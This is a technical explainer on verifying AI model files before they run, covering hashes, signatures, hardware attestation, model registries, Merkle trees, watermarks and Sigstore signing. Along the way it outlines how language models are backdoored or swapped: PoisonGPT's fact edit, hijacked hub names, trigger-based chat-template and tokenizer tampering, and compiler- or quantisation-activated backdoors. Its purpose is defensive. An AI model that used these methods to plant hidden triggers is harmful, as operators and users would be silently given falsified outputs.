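# Verifying that an AI model is authentic before it runs: hardware attestation, registries of verified models and trusted authorities

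## What is checked, by whom, and against which threats

Model authentication means checking, before a computer runs an AI model, that the model's files are exactly those that a named party released or approved. Most of their bulk consists of weights, the numbers that training produced; the rest is configuration, a vocabulary for splitting text into units, and sometimes program code. Someone could swap or edit the files at any point between the publisher and the accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model, including on download sites, in storage, or while administrators handle them. To detect such changes, the machine computes a short fingerprint of the files and looks it up in a list of verified models. If the model is not listed, the machine queries an outside authority.

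In a 2023 demonstration called *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They used Rank-One Model Editing, a method that rewrites a single association inside a trained model, so that the model identified Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, under the name "EleuterAI", with one "h" missing. On other subjects the model answered as before. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%, so a platform that screened uploads by benchmark would not have distinguished the two models.

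The harm was slight. Motherboard reported just over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled the model, and Huynh thought most of the downloaders knew what they were getting. His company, Mithril Security, was also announcing a product for proving where models come from, and Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) called the exercise partly a promotional stunt. Two years later, the security vendor Barracuda still knew of no confirmed case of attackers releasing a poisoned model to the public (*PoisonGPT*, 2025). Comparing the files with a fingerprint from EleutherAI would have caught the edit, because it changed bytes in the weights, but a fingerprint copied from the fake page would have matched the altered files.

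An operator with 10,000 accelerator servers, each holding the same five approved models of 140 GB each, stores 50,000 copies, or about 7 petabytes. One altered copy is enough to give some customers wrong answers, and nobody will find it by reading the weights.

### What can go wrong between release and execution

A name on a model hub can come to point to a different model. When an author deletes an account on Hugging Face, anyone can register the name again. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, registered such names for models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered to customers. They added code that opened a connection back to their own servers, deployed the models, and got into the machines that served them on both platforms. Transfers of ownership are worse because Hugging Face redirects the old name to the new one, so requests for the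 old name keep working. If an attacker then registers the old name, the same requests silently fetch the attacker's files. Google now scans daily for orphaned models.

Other attackers imitate a publisher. AI-Radar's *A Sophisticated Attack Undermines Trust in Public LLM Registries* describes a repository that posed as an OpenAI release and delivered data-stealing malware to Windows machines. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads, though the attackers may have inflated the count. In such cases the weights may be harmless and the danger is code in other files, which is a good reason to fingerprint every file.

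An attacker can replace a correctly chosen model while it is in storage. Hadad (2026), in *Pickle in the Middle*, found that Google's software kit for Vertex AI placed uploads in a storage bucket with a predictable name, and checked that the bucket existed without checking who owned it. An attacker could therefore create the bucket first and wait for an upload. Google's service read an uploaded model after about 2.5 seconds, and Hadad's function detected the upload within about 0.8 seconds and replaced the file in time. Google completed its fix in April 2026, and according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads*, the discoverers had seen no exploitation in the wild. A fingerprint taken before the upload would have been correct but would not have revealed the replacement, so the check has to cover the bytes that the accelerator receives.

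An insider with administrator access to the servers does not need to rely on such a race. They can replace a model at any time, and can also edit the comparison program or the list it uses. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) therefore assumes an attacker who controls every machine, network and storage bucket outside the protected hardware environment.

A host could also save money by selling the full model and serving a quantised version, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A 140 GB model with 16-bit weights shrinks to roughly 70 GB at 8 bits and costs less to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a customer could tell the difference. Its text classifiers separated original from quantised outputs with accuracies between about 49% and 52%, no better than guessing, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model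 scored 78.17% on the knowledge test MMLU in full and 77.84% quantised. However, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which used a different set of prompts, reports near-perfect detection of 8-bit quantisation on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but chance-level detection on the 8-billion version. A host can also send only some requests to the cheaper model, which *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect.

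It is unclear how often this happens. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites a mid-2024 audit of nine commercial providers in which 11 of 31 endpoints gave outputs that differed statistically from those of Meta's reference weights. These differences are not necessarily fraud. Cai and colleagues found that even with randomness switched off, commercial services never exactly reproduced the outputs of a local copy, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A quantised model is far easier to detect inside the server, because its file has a different fingerprint, but this helps customers only if they receive the fingerprint in a form that the host cannot forge.

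Rollback is hard to detect because an old version of a model is still authentic. If a publisher withdraws a release after finding a flaw and someone puts it back on a server, the contents are genuine and the publisher's signature is still valid. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) lists an older checkpoint among the things a host may serve in place of the expected model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of the same attack on protected software, in which attackers restore a retired version to exploit a known vulnerability. Comparing contents against a list of approved versions won't detect the rollback until someone removes the withdrawn version from that list.

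### Digests, signatures and roots of trust

The fingerprint is the digest produced by a cryptographic hash function, H, which turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit (32-byte) digest whether the input is a single word or a 140 GB model. The same input always gives the same digest, and flipping any one of the model's 1.12 trillion bits changes about half of the digest's bits.

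Security depends on two properties of the hash function H. First, given a file x, nobody can feasibly find a different file x′ with H(x′) = H(x), which prevents an attacker from substituting another file for an approved model. For SHA-256, a brute-force search takes on the order of 2^256 attempts. Second, nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same digest, although that search is shorter, at about 2^128 attempts. This prevents a dishonest publisher from preparing a harmless file and a harmful one with the same digest, submitting the harmless one for approval and shipping the other.

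Anyone can compute a digest, so a digital signature is needed to show who vouches for it. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes the signature from the digest and the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it. Signing the 32-byte digest therefore covers all 140 GB. To show whose public key it is, a trusted party issues a certificate, a signed statement that ties the key to a name. Model signing applies this method to a model's files.

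The program that checks signatures is also a file that somebody could alter, and so is the program that checks that program. This series of checks ends at the root of trust, a part of the chip that has its own secret key. Every later check depends on the root of trust being correct. Trust extends from there in stages. In an example from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, code in read-only memory takes a digest of the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader does the same for the operating system's kernel. Such a digest, which trusted hardware or software computes over what is about to load, is called a measurement. The chain can continue to an application and then to a model.

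A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operator cannot read or alter by ordinary software means, though the isolation does not rule out physical attacks on the chip. Recent NVIDIA accelerators offer one. Cai and colleagues served an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from a single H100 with and without the TEE, and found that it reduced throughput by just under 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with only one.

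Attestation combines these parts. The chip leaves the factory with a key pair and a certificate from its manufacturer. When a verifier asks what the machine is running, the hardware signs its measurements along with a random number that the verifier has just chosen, so that the machine cannot replay an old answer. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, then compares the measurements with reference values, the digests that genuine contents should have. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) adds that attestation does nothing for security unless something depends on the outcome, so it is not enough to record attestations in a log that nobody reads.

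### Whether the machine is genuine, and whether the model is

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards, published RFC 9334 in January 2023 to give remote attestation a common vocabulary. It describes an architecture and prescribes no protocol. The roles it defines are assigned differently in two cases that people often confuse: a customer of the operator must determine whether the machine is genuine, and the machine must determine whether the model is genuine.

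| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | A customer checks a server | A server checks a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The server | None: files cannot attest, so the server measures them |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence against reference values and a policy | A service that the customer trusts | The server, using its local list; the outside authority for unknown models |
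| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | The customer, who sends data or withholds it | The server, which runs the model or refuses |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that produces the evidence | The chip's manufacturer | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected values | The suppliers of the server's firmware and software | The model's publisher, or whoever approved it |

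One party may hold several roles, as the server does in the last column. The verifier's result can also reach the relying party in different ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester gets a result from the verifier and shows it to each relying party. In their background-check model, the relying party forwards the attester's evidence to the verifier.

A genuine machine can run the wrong model. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the protected program is a generic loader that serves many models, so its measurement is the same whether it loads the approved weights or PoisonGPT. Conversely, even if a server checks its models correctly, a remote customer who has no evidence about the server cannot distinguish it from one running a patched program that always prints "approved".

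DeepAttest, built by Chen, Fu and colleagues to protect intellectual property, is an early example of hardware that checks the model. It allows only models with a device-specific fingerprint to run on the protected device. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes combining Intel's machine attestation with cryptographic checks of the model. The natural way to combine them is to include the model's measurement in the machine's signed statement, so that the customer can verify together that the chip is real and that it loaded this model. An operator that trusts its own servers and staff and worries only about bad downloads can use the model check alone, but one that has outside customers or worries about insiders needs both checks.

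### The procedure in order

For the operator with 10,000 servers, the whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Identify. Before deployment, the publisher or the operator derives a model identifier for each approved model, usually a digest over all its files. Five models need five identifiers, 160 bytes in total.
2. Measure. When a server is about to load a model, trusted hardware or software computes the same value over the bytes on their way to the accelerator.
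3. Look up. The server searches for the result in its local registry, the protected list of models already verified. On an ordinary day every load ends its search here.
4. Ask. If the registry has no match, the server sends the identifier (32 bytes, not 140 GB) to an attestation authority, the outside service that answers whether a model is approved.
5. Allow or refuse. The accelerator runs an approved model and no other. If the authority does not answer, the server either refuses the model (it fails closed) or runs it anyway (it fails open), and the operator has to decide which beforehand.
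6. Record. The server logs the identifier, the time, the decision and the basis for it, so that the operator can later find every machine that ran a given model.
7. Revoke. When someone withdraws an approval, the news has to reach all 10,000 registries.

Suppose an employee puts a quantised copy of a model on one server. Its measurement differs from the original's, the registry has no match, the authority has no record of the identifier, and the server does not run it. If the employee instead restores last year's withdrawn release, it passes the lookup unless the revocation has already arrived. A tampered model such as PoisonGPT passes every check if the operator originally took its identifier from the wrong page.

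### What a passed check leaves open

A match shows that the bytes are the expected ones, but not that the model is trustworthy. A publisher can train a backdoor into its own model, a hidden behaviour that appears only on some trigger, and the model will still pass every authenticity check. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* describes such backdoors as nearly invisible to static analysis and code review, because they consist of statistical patterns in the weights. After Hugging Face disabled the fake PoisonGPT repository, Huynh and Hardouin directed readers to a copy under Mithril Security's own name. That copy is an authentic Mithril Security model, but it still produces the false claim that Gagarin walked on the moon.

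Authentic files may not work. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) describes quantised models that were already non-functional in the public registries that distribute them, and it cites research in which quantising a model triggers malicious behaviour. A quantised version therefore needs its own approval, separate from the original's. A digest covers only the model's files, so the host can still change the hidden instructions that precede each conversation or the settings that control how the model picks its words.

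Evidence that a model is safe and accurate must be gathered separately and tied to the same identifier. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes one way to do this, which is to load the model and the audit code into a TEE, run the benchmarks there, and publish the signed results in a registry where users can look them up. The benchmarks still have to cover the relevant failures, since ToxiGen, for example, does not test whether a model knows who walked on the moon.

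## Deriving an identifier for a model

Before a server can look a model up, someone has to decide which files the identifier covers. The weights account for nearly all of the 140 GB, but the remaining few megabytes of files also determine what the model does. Most of these files are plain text that anyone with write access can edit, and a hash of only the weights would not detect those edits.

### What the identifier has to cover

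The chat template is the clearest example of the problem. It is a small program that runs on every request and turns the conversation into the single stream of text that the model reads, with markers for who wrote what. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, treat a released model as a pair M = (θ, T), where θ is the weights and T the template. They replaced T with a version T′ that checks the user's latest message for a trigger phrase and, if it finds one, inserts a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's instructions. Otherwise T′ behaves exactly like T. The change takes fewer than ten lines. Across eighteen models, the trigger cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable change on ordinary requests, and the altered files passed Hugging Face's automated security scans.

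The identifier H(θ) covers only the weights, so (θ, T) and (θ, T′) have the same identifier even though their templates differ. In GGUF, a single-file format for quantised models, the template is in the same file as the weights, so a digest of the whole file covers both. Other formats store the template with the tokenizer, where the attack in *BadTemplate* (2026) inserts a similar instruction. Checking templates separately also looks practical, because Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct ones in more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face.

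A tokenizer converts text into numbered units, called tokens, and back. A model outputs only numbers, and a file called tokenizer.json supplies the text for each. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) notes that converting the numbers back into text is the last step before the output reaches a user or another program. If "approve" and "reject" are single tokens, an attacker who swaps their entries reverses the model's decisions without changing the weights. According to NVIDIA, common tokenizer software doesn't enforce a one-to-one mapping, so someone who can write to the file can map any string to any number. ControlPlane's *Tampered Tokenizers* adds that the change survives fine-tuning, so models built on the altered one inherit it.

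The configuration file sets the number of layers, the longest input the model accepts, and other properties. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in secure hardware, lists shortening the longest accepted input among the changes a provider could make without telling anyone. The configuration can also direct the loading program to other files. NVIDIA notes that a configuration value may cause the program to fetch a tokenizer from Hugging Face, often without the user noticing. An identifier that covers the configuration but not the file it points to stays the same even if that file changes.

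A model's architecture may be defined in the serving program's code, in which case the configuration only selects it. It may instead be stored in the model file as a compute graph, which lists operations and the connections between them, as in ONNX, an exchange format for models. *ShadowLogic* (2025) shows how an attacker can add conditional operations to that graph so that a trigger changes the output without any change to the weights.

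Some formats can also carry ordinary program code. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes how attackers can embed shell commands in SavedModel, a format of Google's TensorFlow software. The commands run when a program loads the model, without changing its predictions. Operators can set most loaders to refuse such code, but this protection may fail. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7669* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, records a flaw in SGLang, a program for serving models, that allowed code injection even when the setting that permits such code was off. INCIBE rates the flaw as medium severity and difficult to exploit.

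A base model's digest does not cover separate add-ons, so it stays the same whichever adapter or steering vector is used. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises the base model. A steering vector is an even smaller list of numbers that the serving program adds to the model's internal state at one layer to push its answers in some direction. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) compares clean and poisoned vectors with the same advertised attribute, for example "spanish" for Google's small Gemma-2-2B model. The attacker chooses the strength at which the attack works best while a quick check of the advertised attribute still looks plausible.

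An operator that uses adapters should approve each pairing of a base model and an adapter, because an adapter that behaves well on one base model may behave badly on another. If an operator had five base models and each could take any of 20 adapters, the registry would need 25 digests and a list of which of the 100 pairs are allowed.

The safest rule is that the identifier covers every file the loader reads, and the loader cannot read anything else. The operator can exempt a file that demonstrably has no effect, such as a licence text, but sorting harmless files from harmful ones takes more work than hashing a few extra megabytes.

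### One hash, a manifest or a tree

The simplest identifier is a single digest over all the files, joined in a fixed order. The input should include each file's name and length, because otherwise an attacker could move bytes from the end of one file to the start of the next without changing the digest. With a single digest, the server has to read all 140 GB before it can verify any of the model, and a mismatch doesn't show which file changed.

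A manifest lists each file with its digest, and the digest of the manifest serves as the model's identifier. If the weights come in 30 files, the manifest takes up a few kilobytes. The server can hash several files at once, and a mismatch shows which file is different. When a publisher corrects a chat template, one entry changes and anyone can see that the weights are the same. The checking program must reject files that are not on the list as well as files whose digests don't match, since a loader might otherwise load an extra script from the same folder.

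With a manifest, the smallest unit that a server can check is still a file, perhaps 5 GB of weights. A Merkle tree makes the unit much smaller. The program cuts the data into blocks of 4,096 bytes and computes a 32-byte hash of each. It packs those hashes into blocks of the same size, 128 to a block, and hashes those blocks in turn, until a single block is left. The hash of that last block is the root. For a 140 GB model:

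| Level | Blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Model data | 34,179,688 | 140 GB |
| First level of hashes | 267,029 | 1.09 GB |
| Second level | 2,087 | 8.5 MB |
| Third level | 17 | 70 KB |
| Fourth level | 1 | 4 KB |
| Root | – | 32 bytes |

The four levels of hash blocks take up about 1.10 GB, or 0.79% of the model's size. Tinfoil, which uses a tree of this shape, measured an overhead of about 0.8%. Each server in the example would store 5.5 GB of hashes for its five models. The whole fleet would store about 55 TB of hashes, compared with 7 petabytes of weights.

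To check one data block, the server hashes it and compares the result with the entry in the first-level block above. It then hashes that block, compares the result with the entry at the second level, and continues to the root. This takes five hashes and 16 KB of extra reading, whereas checking a single digest would require reading all 140 GB. Only the 32-byte root needs protection. The rest of the tree can sit on an untrusted disk, because any change to it would produce a different root. A tree that joined hashes in pairs would need 26 levels and about twice the storage, although the proof for any one block would be shorter, at 832 bytes.

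A tree takes more work to set up reproducibly because its root depends on the block size, the hash function and the exact position of every file. Tinfoil's tool, Modelwrap, deals with this by downloading a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, checking the files against the site's checksums and arranging the folders in a standard way. It then packs everything into a read-only disk image and builds the tree over the image. The root therefore covers the configuration as well as the weights, and anyone can repeat the process for a public model and compare roots. The process took about four minutes for a 183 GB model.

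An operator who loads models from disks that others can write to has a good reason to build the tree. For shipping and approving models, a manifest is easier to read and compare. An operator can use both by listing the tree's root in the manifest. The registry should record the method with each identifier, since the three methods give different identifiers for identical files.

### Why one model has many identifiers

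A digest identifies a sequence of bytes, and the same model can be stored as many different sequences. Converting a model from SafeTensors, a format that stores only weights and some labels, to GGUF changes the digest even if every weight keeps its value, because the conversion rearranges the data and adds other information. Splitting the weights into 40 files instead of 30 also changes the manifest.

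A model can be identified by hashing its weights layer by layer in an agreed order, regardless of how the file stores them, so repackaging the model would not change the hash. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes such a hash, with a Merkle tree over the layers for large models. The hash covers only the weights, so the operator would still need a digest of the template, the tokenizer and the model's other components.

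Quantisation changes the weights' values, so no choice of ordering will give the quantised model the same identifier as the original. Fogel and colleagues observe that publishers typically release full-precision weights and leave community members to produce the quantised GGUF files that people run. As of April 2026, GGUF made up about 89.5% of the quantised models on Hugging Face. The original publisher has often never handled or signed the quantised file an operator downloads.

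Compilation changes a model even more. A compiler translates the model into instructions for a particular chip and rearranges the arithmetic to make it faster. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) give an example in which ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0 becomes 0.1x + 0.2. The constant 0.2 appears nowhere in the original. The results may also differ slightly, because computers round after each operation and (a + b) + c can round differently from a + (b + c). The researchers tested three compilers and found a difference every time, although never more than about a millionth.

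Some compiled code doesn't exist until the model first runs. Triton, a language for writing programs for graphics chips, compiles each function when a server needs it and stores the result for reuse. Someone who replaces the stored code changes what the chip executes, even though the publisher's files still match their digests. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) applies signatures to this code too.

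If the operator runs each of its five models at two precisions on three generations of chip, it has 30 identifiers, and it may get a new set with every compiler update. Storing them takes only 960 bytes, but it is difficult to find someone who can vouch for each one.

### Vouching for a converted model

The publisher can make every variant itself and sign each one, so the server needs no special rule for converted models. The signature doesn't prove that the variant came from the original or that it behaves in the same way, so the operator relies on the publisher's testing for that. Making and signing every variant is reasonable for a handful of quantised versions, but less so for compiled ones, because few publishers will want to produce a new signed file for every chip and compiler version that their users have.

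Another approach is for whoever converts the model to attest the conversion by signing a record of what went in and what came out. Sharif's record for quantisation contains digests of the source weights, the quantised file and the conversion tool. For each layer, it also gives the largest difference and the mean squared difference between the original and quantised weights. A verifier can set limits and reject a model if one layer shows an unusually large error, which might mean that somebody edited it. Sharif's document is an individual draft, not a standard. It was submitted to the IETF in March 2026 and expires on 2 October. Intel recommends something similar for whole training pipelines, including a signed digest of the code that transforms the data.

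A dishonest converter can sign a false record. An operator who doubts the record can run the same tool on the same source and compare digests, if the tool gives identical output each time. If it doesn't, the conversion could run inside a TEE, whose hardware signs the record. Either method shows that the named tool processed the named source.

Even an honest conversion can turn a model that looks harmless into a harmful one. Chen, Peng and colleagues built models that passed four backdoor detectors and in which a trigger had no effect before compilation. After they compiled the models with official, unmodified compilers, the trigger worked every time. The attack splits the model in two and amplifies the tiny rounding differences between the halves until they change the answer. A record of this conversion would list the right source, the right tool and normal errors. Sharif cites research in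 which a comparable attack through quantisation succeeded 88.7% of the time. Combining parts of different models carries the same risk. *The Trojan in the Vocabulary* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a token that does nothing in its original model but becomes malicious when a developer transplants it into another. The converted model therefore needs its own tests, even if its origin is well documented.

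Intel's patent US12086290B2, *Integrity verification of pre-compiled artificial intelligence model blobs using model signatures* (Nimmagadda, Vidiyala and Shanmugam, 2024), instead derives the identifier from features of the source model. It was filed in August 2021 and granted three years later. According to the 2021 application, the software puts the model's layers in order and joins their types, attribute names, constants and weights into one long string. It hashes the string and writes the result into a read-only field in the compiled file, called a blob. Before a machine reuses the blob, it computes the hash again from the source model and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, it discards the blob and recompiles the model, which can take hours.

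The identifier survives compilation only because it is stored in the blob as a label. The comparison doesn't cover the compiled instructions, so an attacker who can write to the storage could build a malicious blob, copy the genuine identifier into it and pass the check. Even if the field is read-only to ordinary software, the attacker can still create a new file.

The string also leaves out most of the weights. For the layers with the most weights, it includes only the first and last weight of each channel, a group of weights within a layer. If a channel has 8,192 weights, the string includes 0.02% of them, and editing the others doesn't change the identifier. The method is good at finding a blob that someone has accidentally renamed or paired with the wrong model, which is part of what Intel wanted it for. To detect deliberate tampering, the operator would need a signed record that links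 the source model's identifier to a digest of the blob's own bytes.

### Marks embedded in the weights

Instead of hashing a model, one can hide a mark in its weights and check that the mark is still there. DeepAttest, from 2019, works this way. The hardware's maker chooses a secret string of bits for each device and a set of secret vectors u₁, …, uᵥ. It combines them into a fingerprint

f = b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + … + bᵥuᵥ,

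where bᵢ is +1 if the i-th bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. It then trains the model a little further to minimise

L = L₀ + γ · MSE(f − Xw).

L₀ is the usual measure of the model's errors, w is a vector of averaged weights from one layer, and X is a secret matrix. MSE is the mean squared error, and γ sets how strongly training pulls the weights towards the fingerprint. After training, Xw is close to the fingerprint f, and the model is about as accurate as before. When someone starts the model, the device's TEE computes Xw, recovers the bits and lets the model run only if every bit is correct.

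Chen, Fu and colleagues tested four image classifiers, placing marks in layers that held between 10% and 13% of each model. Marking the models changed their accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. With one check per 100 images, classification took an average of 7.2% longer on an Intel processor and 4.4% longer on a graphics chip, which they simulated because they found no real one with a TEE. Intact models produced no bit errors. Adding fairly small amounts of random noise to the marked layer caused bit errors, so the device refused the altered models.

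DeepAttest can miss changes outside the marked layer. It shuffles the weights in memory so that an attacker can't tell which blocks carry the mark. The DeepAttest paper gives a formula for the chance that an attacker who overwrites blocks at random escapes detection, which simplifies to e^(−λn), where λ is the share of blocks with the mark and n is the number overwritten. If λ is 0.1, an attacker who changes one block escapes detection about 90% of the time, whereas a digest would detect that change every time. The attacker has to change about 23 blocks before the chance of escaping DeepAttest drops to 10%.

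The scheme would also be awkward for the operator with 10,000 servers. A separate mark for each device would require 50,000 rounds of extra training, each producing a model with a different digest. The largest model in the tests was 277 MB, about 1/500 the size of the operator's models. A single mark for the whole fleet would avoid the repeated training, but a model copied from one server would then run on all the others.

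To forge the mark, an attacker needs the secret matrix, the secret vectors, the bits and the locations of the marked weights, and finding all of them by brute force is infeasible. But the device has to hold these secrets, and *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design* (2023) acknowledges that a leak from the TEE could reveal the fingerprint and help an attacker forge it. A digest doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't need to be kept secret.

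Baidu has patented a more general arrangement in which the accelerator itself checks the watermark (*Systems and methods for verifying a watermark of an AI model*, US patent 11582260, 2023). When an application sends the accelerator a request to run a model, the accelerator reads the watermark type from the model's metadata, extracts the watermark and checks it under the policy for that type. It then returns a proof with the results. One type of watermark consists of dummy layers or altered weights, and the other comes from training the model on hidden examples that make it respond in a recognisable way.

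Baidu's watermark identifies a model's maker, which is useful in a dispute about ownership, but a tampered copy may well keep the watermark. The PoisonGPT edit, for instance, could easily have left a watermark in another layer intact. The patent also allows a policy that requires a valid signature over the marked model, and checking that signature would detect the edit.

### Recognising a model by its responses

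Intel's patent application 18/676,413, *Methods and Apparatus to Verify the Integrity of a Model*, addresses the risk that someone might alter a model after deployment. The Daily Upside's *Intel Patent Could Help Build Security Trust in Enterprise AI* explains the procedure. Before deployment, the owner feeds the model inputs chosen to activate as many of its neurons as possible and stores the outputs. After deployment, a trusted execution environment (TEE) feeds the model the same inputs and compares the outputs with the stored ones. The TEE can also test the model layer by layer.

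Comparing outputs on a chosen set of inputs works for a converted model, as long as the comparison allows for small numerical differences. But it can only find changes that affect the outputs on those inputs. If an altered model behaves differently on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests will miss the change 99% of the time. A backdoor with a secret trigger phrase is likely to activate even more rarely. Testing each layer should help detect edited weights, since an edit usually shifts a layer's output slightly on many inputs, even when the final answer stays the same. Layer tests can't detect a modified chat template if they bypass the template.

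Chen, Peng and colleagues met the same limit when they studied whether compilation preserves a model's decisions. In their first study, each compiled model chose the same label as the original on 100 random inputs. They then searched for inputs on which a model's two leading answers nearly tied, and in 31 of the 100 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face they found inputs for which compilation changed the result. Agreement on a sample doesn't establish agreement on all inputs, and checking every possible input is infeasible.

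The tolerance is hard to set. A genuine model's outputs can vary slightly with the hardware and software, so requiring an exact match would reject some genuine models. A looser match can accept a model with small edits, and the compiler attack needed only small differences. An attacker who learns the test inputs can also train an altered model to give the expected outputs on them, so the owner would have to keep the inputs secret and replace them from time to time.

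| Method | Which changes it detects | After quantisation or compilation | What an attacker needs to forge a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest of the contents | Any changed bit in the files covered | Fails; every variant needs its own reference value | About 2^256 attempts for SHA-256 |
| Mark in the weights | Changes that damage the mark | May pass, depending on how much error the check allows | The secret key and the position of the mark, or an edit that avoids it |
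| Responses to chosen inputs | Changes that show up on those inputs | Can pass within a set tolerance | Knowledge of the inputs, or an edit that they don't reach |

Only the digest is exact enough to decide whether a model may run. The other methods are more useful earlier, when the operator is considering a new variant. Engineers can compare a compiled model's responses with the original's on a large set of inputs, over hours if necessary, and look closely at near-ties. If they are satisfied, they compute and approve the digest of the compiled files, and each of the 10,000 servers then needs to compare only 32 bytes.

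## Signing a model so that others can recognise it

A server that has computed a model's identifier needs a genuine value to compare it with. If the operator computes that value from its own download, a later match shows only that the files haven't changed since then. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) makes the same point about software packages, where a stored hash can't show that the bytes were ever the right ones. To know that the files were genuine when downloaded, the operator needs a statement from someone entitled to make it, in a form that nobody else could have produced.

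*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats a signed statement about a model as a claim by a named author, such as "identity A attests that model X has this digest." A claim can also cover how the model was made or how it scored on a test. Anyone relying on the claim first decides whether to trust A, then checks the signature. If the claim turns out to be false, the signature shows who made it.

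CoSAI recommends the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format. A working group of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, developed it with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The group released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025 and published the format as a specification that June.

### From a folder of files to a signed bundle

Suppose a publisher is about to release one of the operator's 140 GB models as 30 files of weights and six small files, including the configuration, the tokenizer and the chat template. Signing takes five steps.

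1. Hash. The tool computes a digest of each of the 36 files, usually with SHA-256. It can divide very large files into pieces with their own digests.
2. List. It writes a manifest with 36 entries and puts it into a standard form so that the same files always produce the same list. From the list it can also compute a root digest for the whole model.
3. State. It places the manifest in a statement that follows in-toto, a general format for claims about software. One field marks the statement as a model signature, and others can hold further facts about the model.
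4. Sign. The signer's private key signs the statement, and the tool stores statement and signature together in what the format calls an envelope.
5. Bundle. The tool adds whatever a verifier will need to check the signature, such as a certificate, and writes everything to one small file. The publisher stores this file beside the model.

Because the signature is in a separate file, OMS works with any model format and leaves the model's own files unchanged. One signature covers the whole manifest, which rules out mixing signed files that don't belong together. Signing each of the 36 files individually would be simpler, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that it would allow such mixing. For example, an attacker could pair this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and every signature would be valid.

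A signature covers a whole model only if the publisher includes every file. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers on open model hubs rarely do. They often sign the weights or a packaged program and leave out templates and metadata, which people keep editing afterwards.

The root digest is a natural choice for the 32-byte identifier in the operator's registry. The signing tool has a command that prints a model's digest without signing anything. According to *rh model signing*, the PyPI page for Red Hat's build of the tool, this command skips the same files that signing skips. The operator has to record which paths the command skipped, because a server that skips different paths would compute a different digest for the same model.

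### Ways to hold the signing key

OMS uses the same manifest and bundle for every kind of signing key. The kind of key determines what an attacker would have to steal to forge a signature and what the verifier has to know in advance.

| Method | What the signer must protect | What the verifier must have | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key pair | The private key, for as long as anyone accepts it | The public key, from a reliable source | A thief who copies the key can sign anything |
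| Certificate from a private authority | The private key, and the authority that issues certificates | The authority's own certificate | A thief copies the key, or the authority certifies the wrong person |
| Sigstore | The login account or automated workflow that signs | The expected identity and login provider, and Sigstore's public keys | Someone takes over the account or the workflow |

A long-lived key pair is the easiest signing method to understand and needs no outside service. Its owner has to keep the private key secret for years and, if it leaks, send a new public key to everyone who verifies its signatures. Google (2025) observes that the average developer would not want to manage a key this way. Version 1.1 of the tool, from October 2025, can sign with a key held on a hardware security device, which makes the key much harder to copy.

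With a private certificate authority, a company can replace a signing key without contacting every verifier, because verifiers hold the authority's certificate and accept any key it certifies. This method suits a company that already runs such an authority for its other software. It also suits servers without internet access, because checking a Sigstore signature requires contact with Sigstore's public services (Kliukovkin, 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*). A company can also run Sigstore privately.

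Sigstore, a set of free tools and services for signing software, replaces the long-lived key with a login. The signer, either a person or an automated training workflow, logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, which issues a token that confirms the login. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, accepts the token and issues a certificate that ties a newly made public key to the signer's identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The tool signs the model, records the signature and certificate in a public log called Rekor, and saves proof of the log entry in the bundle.

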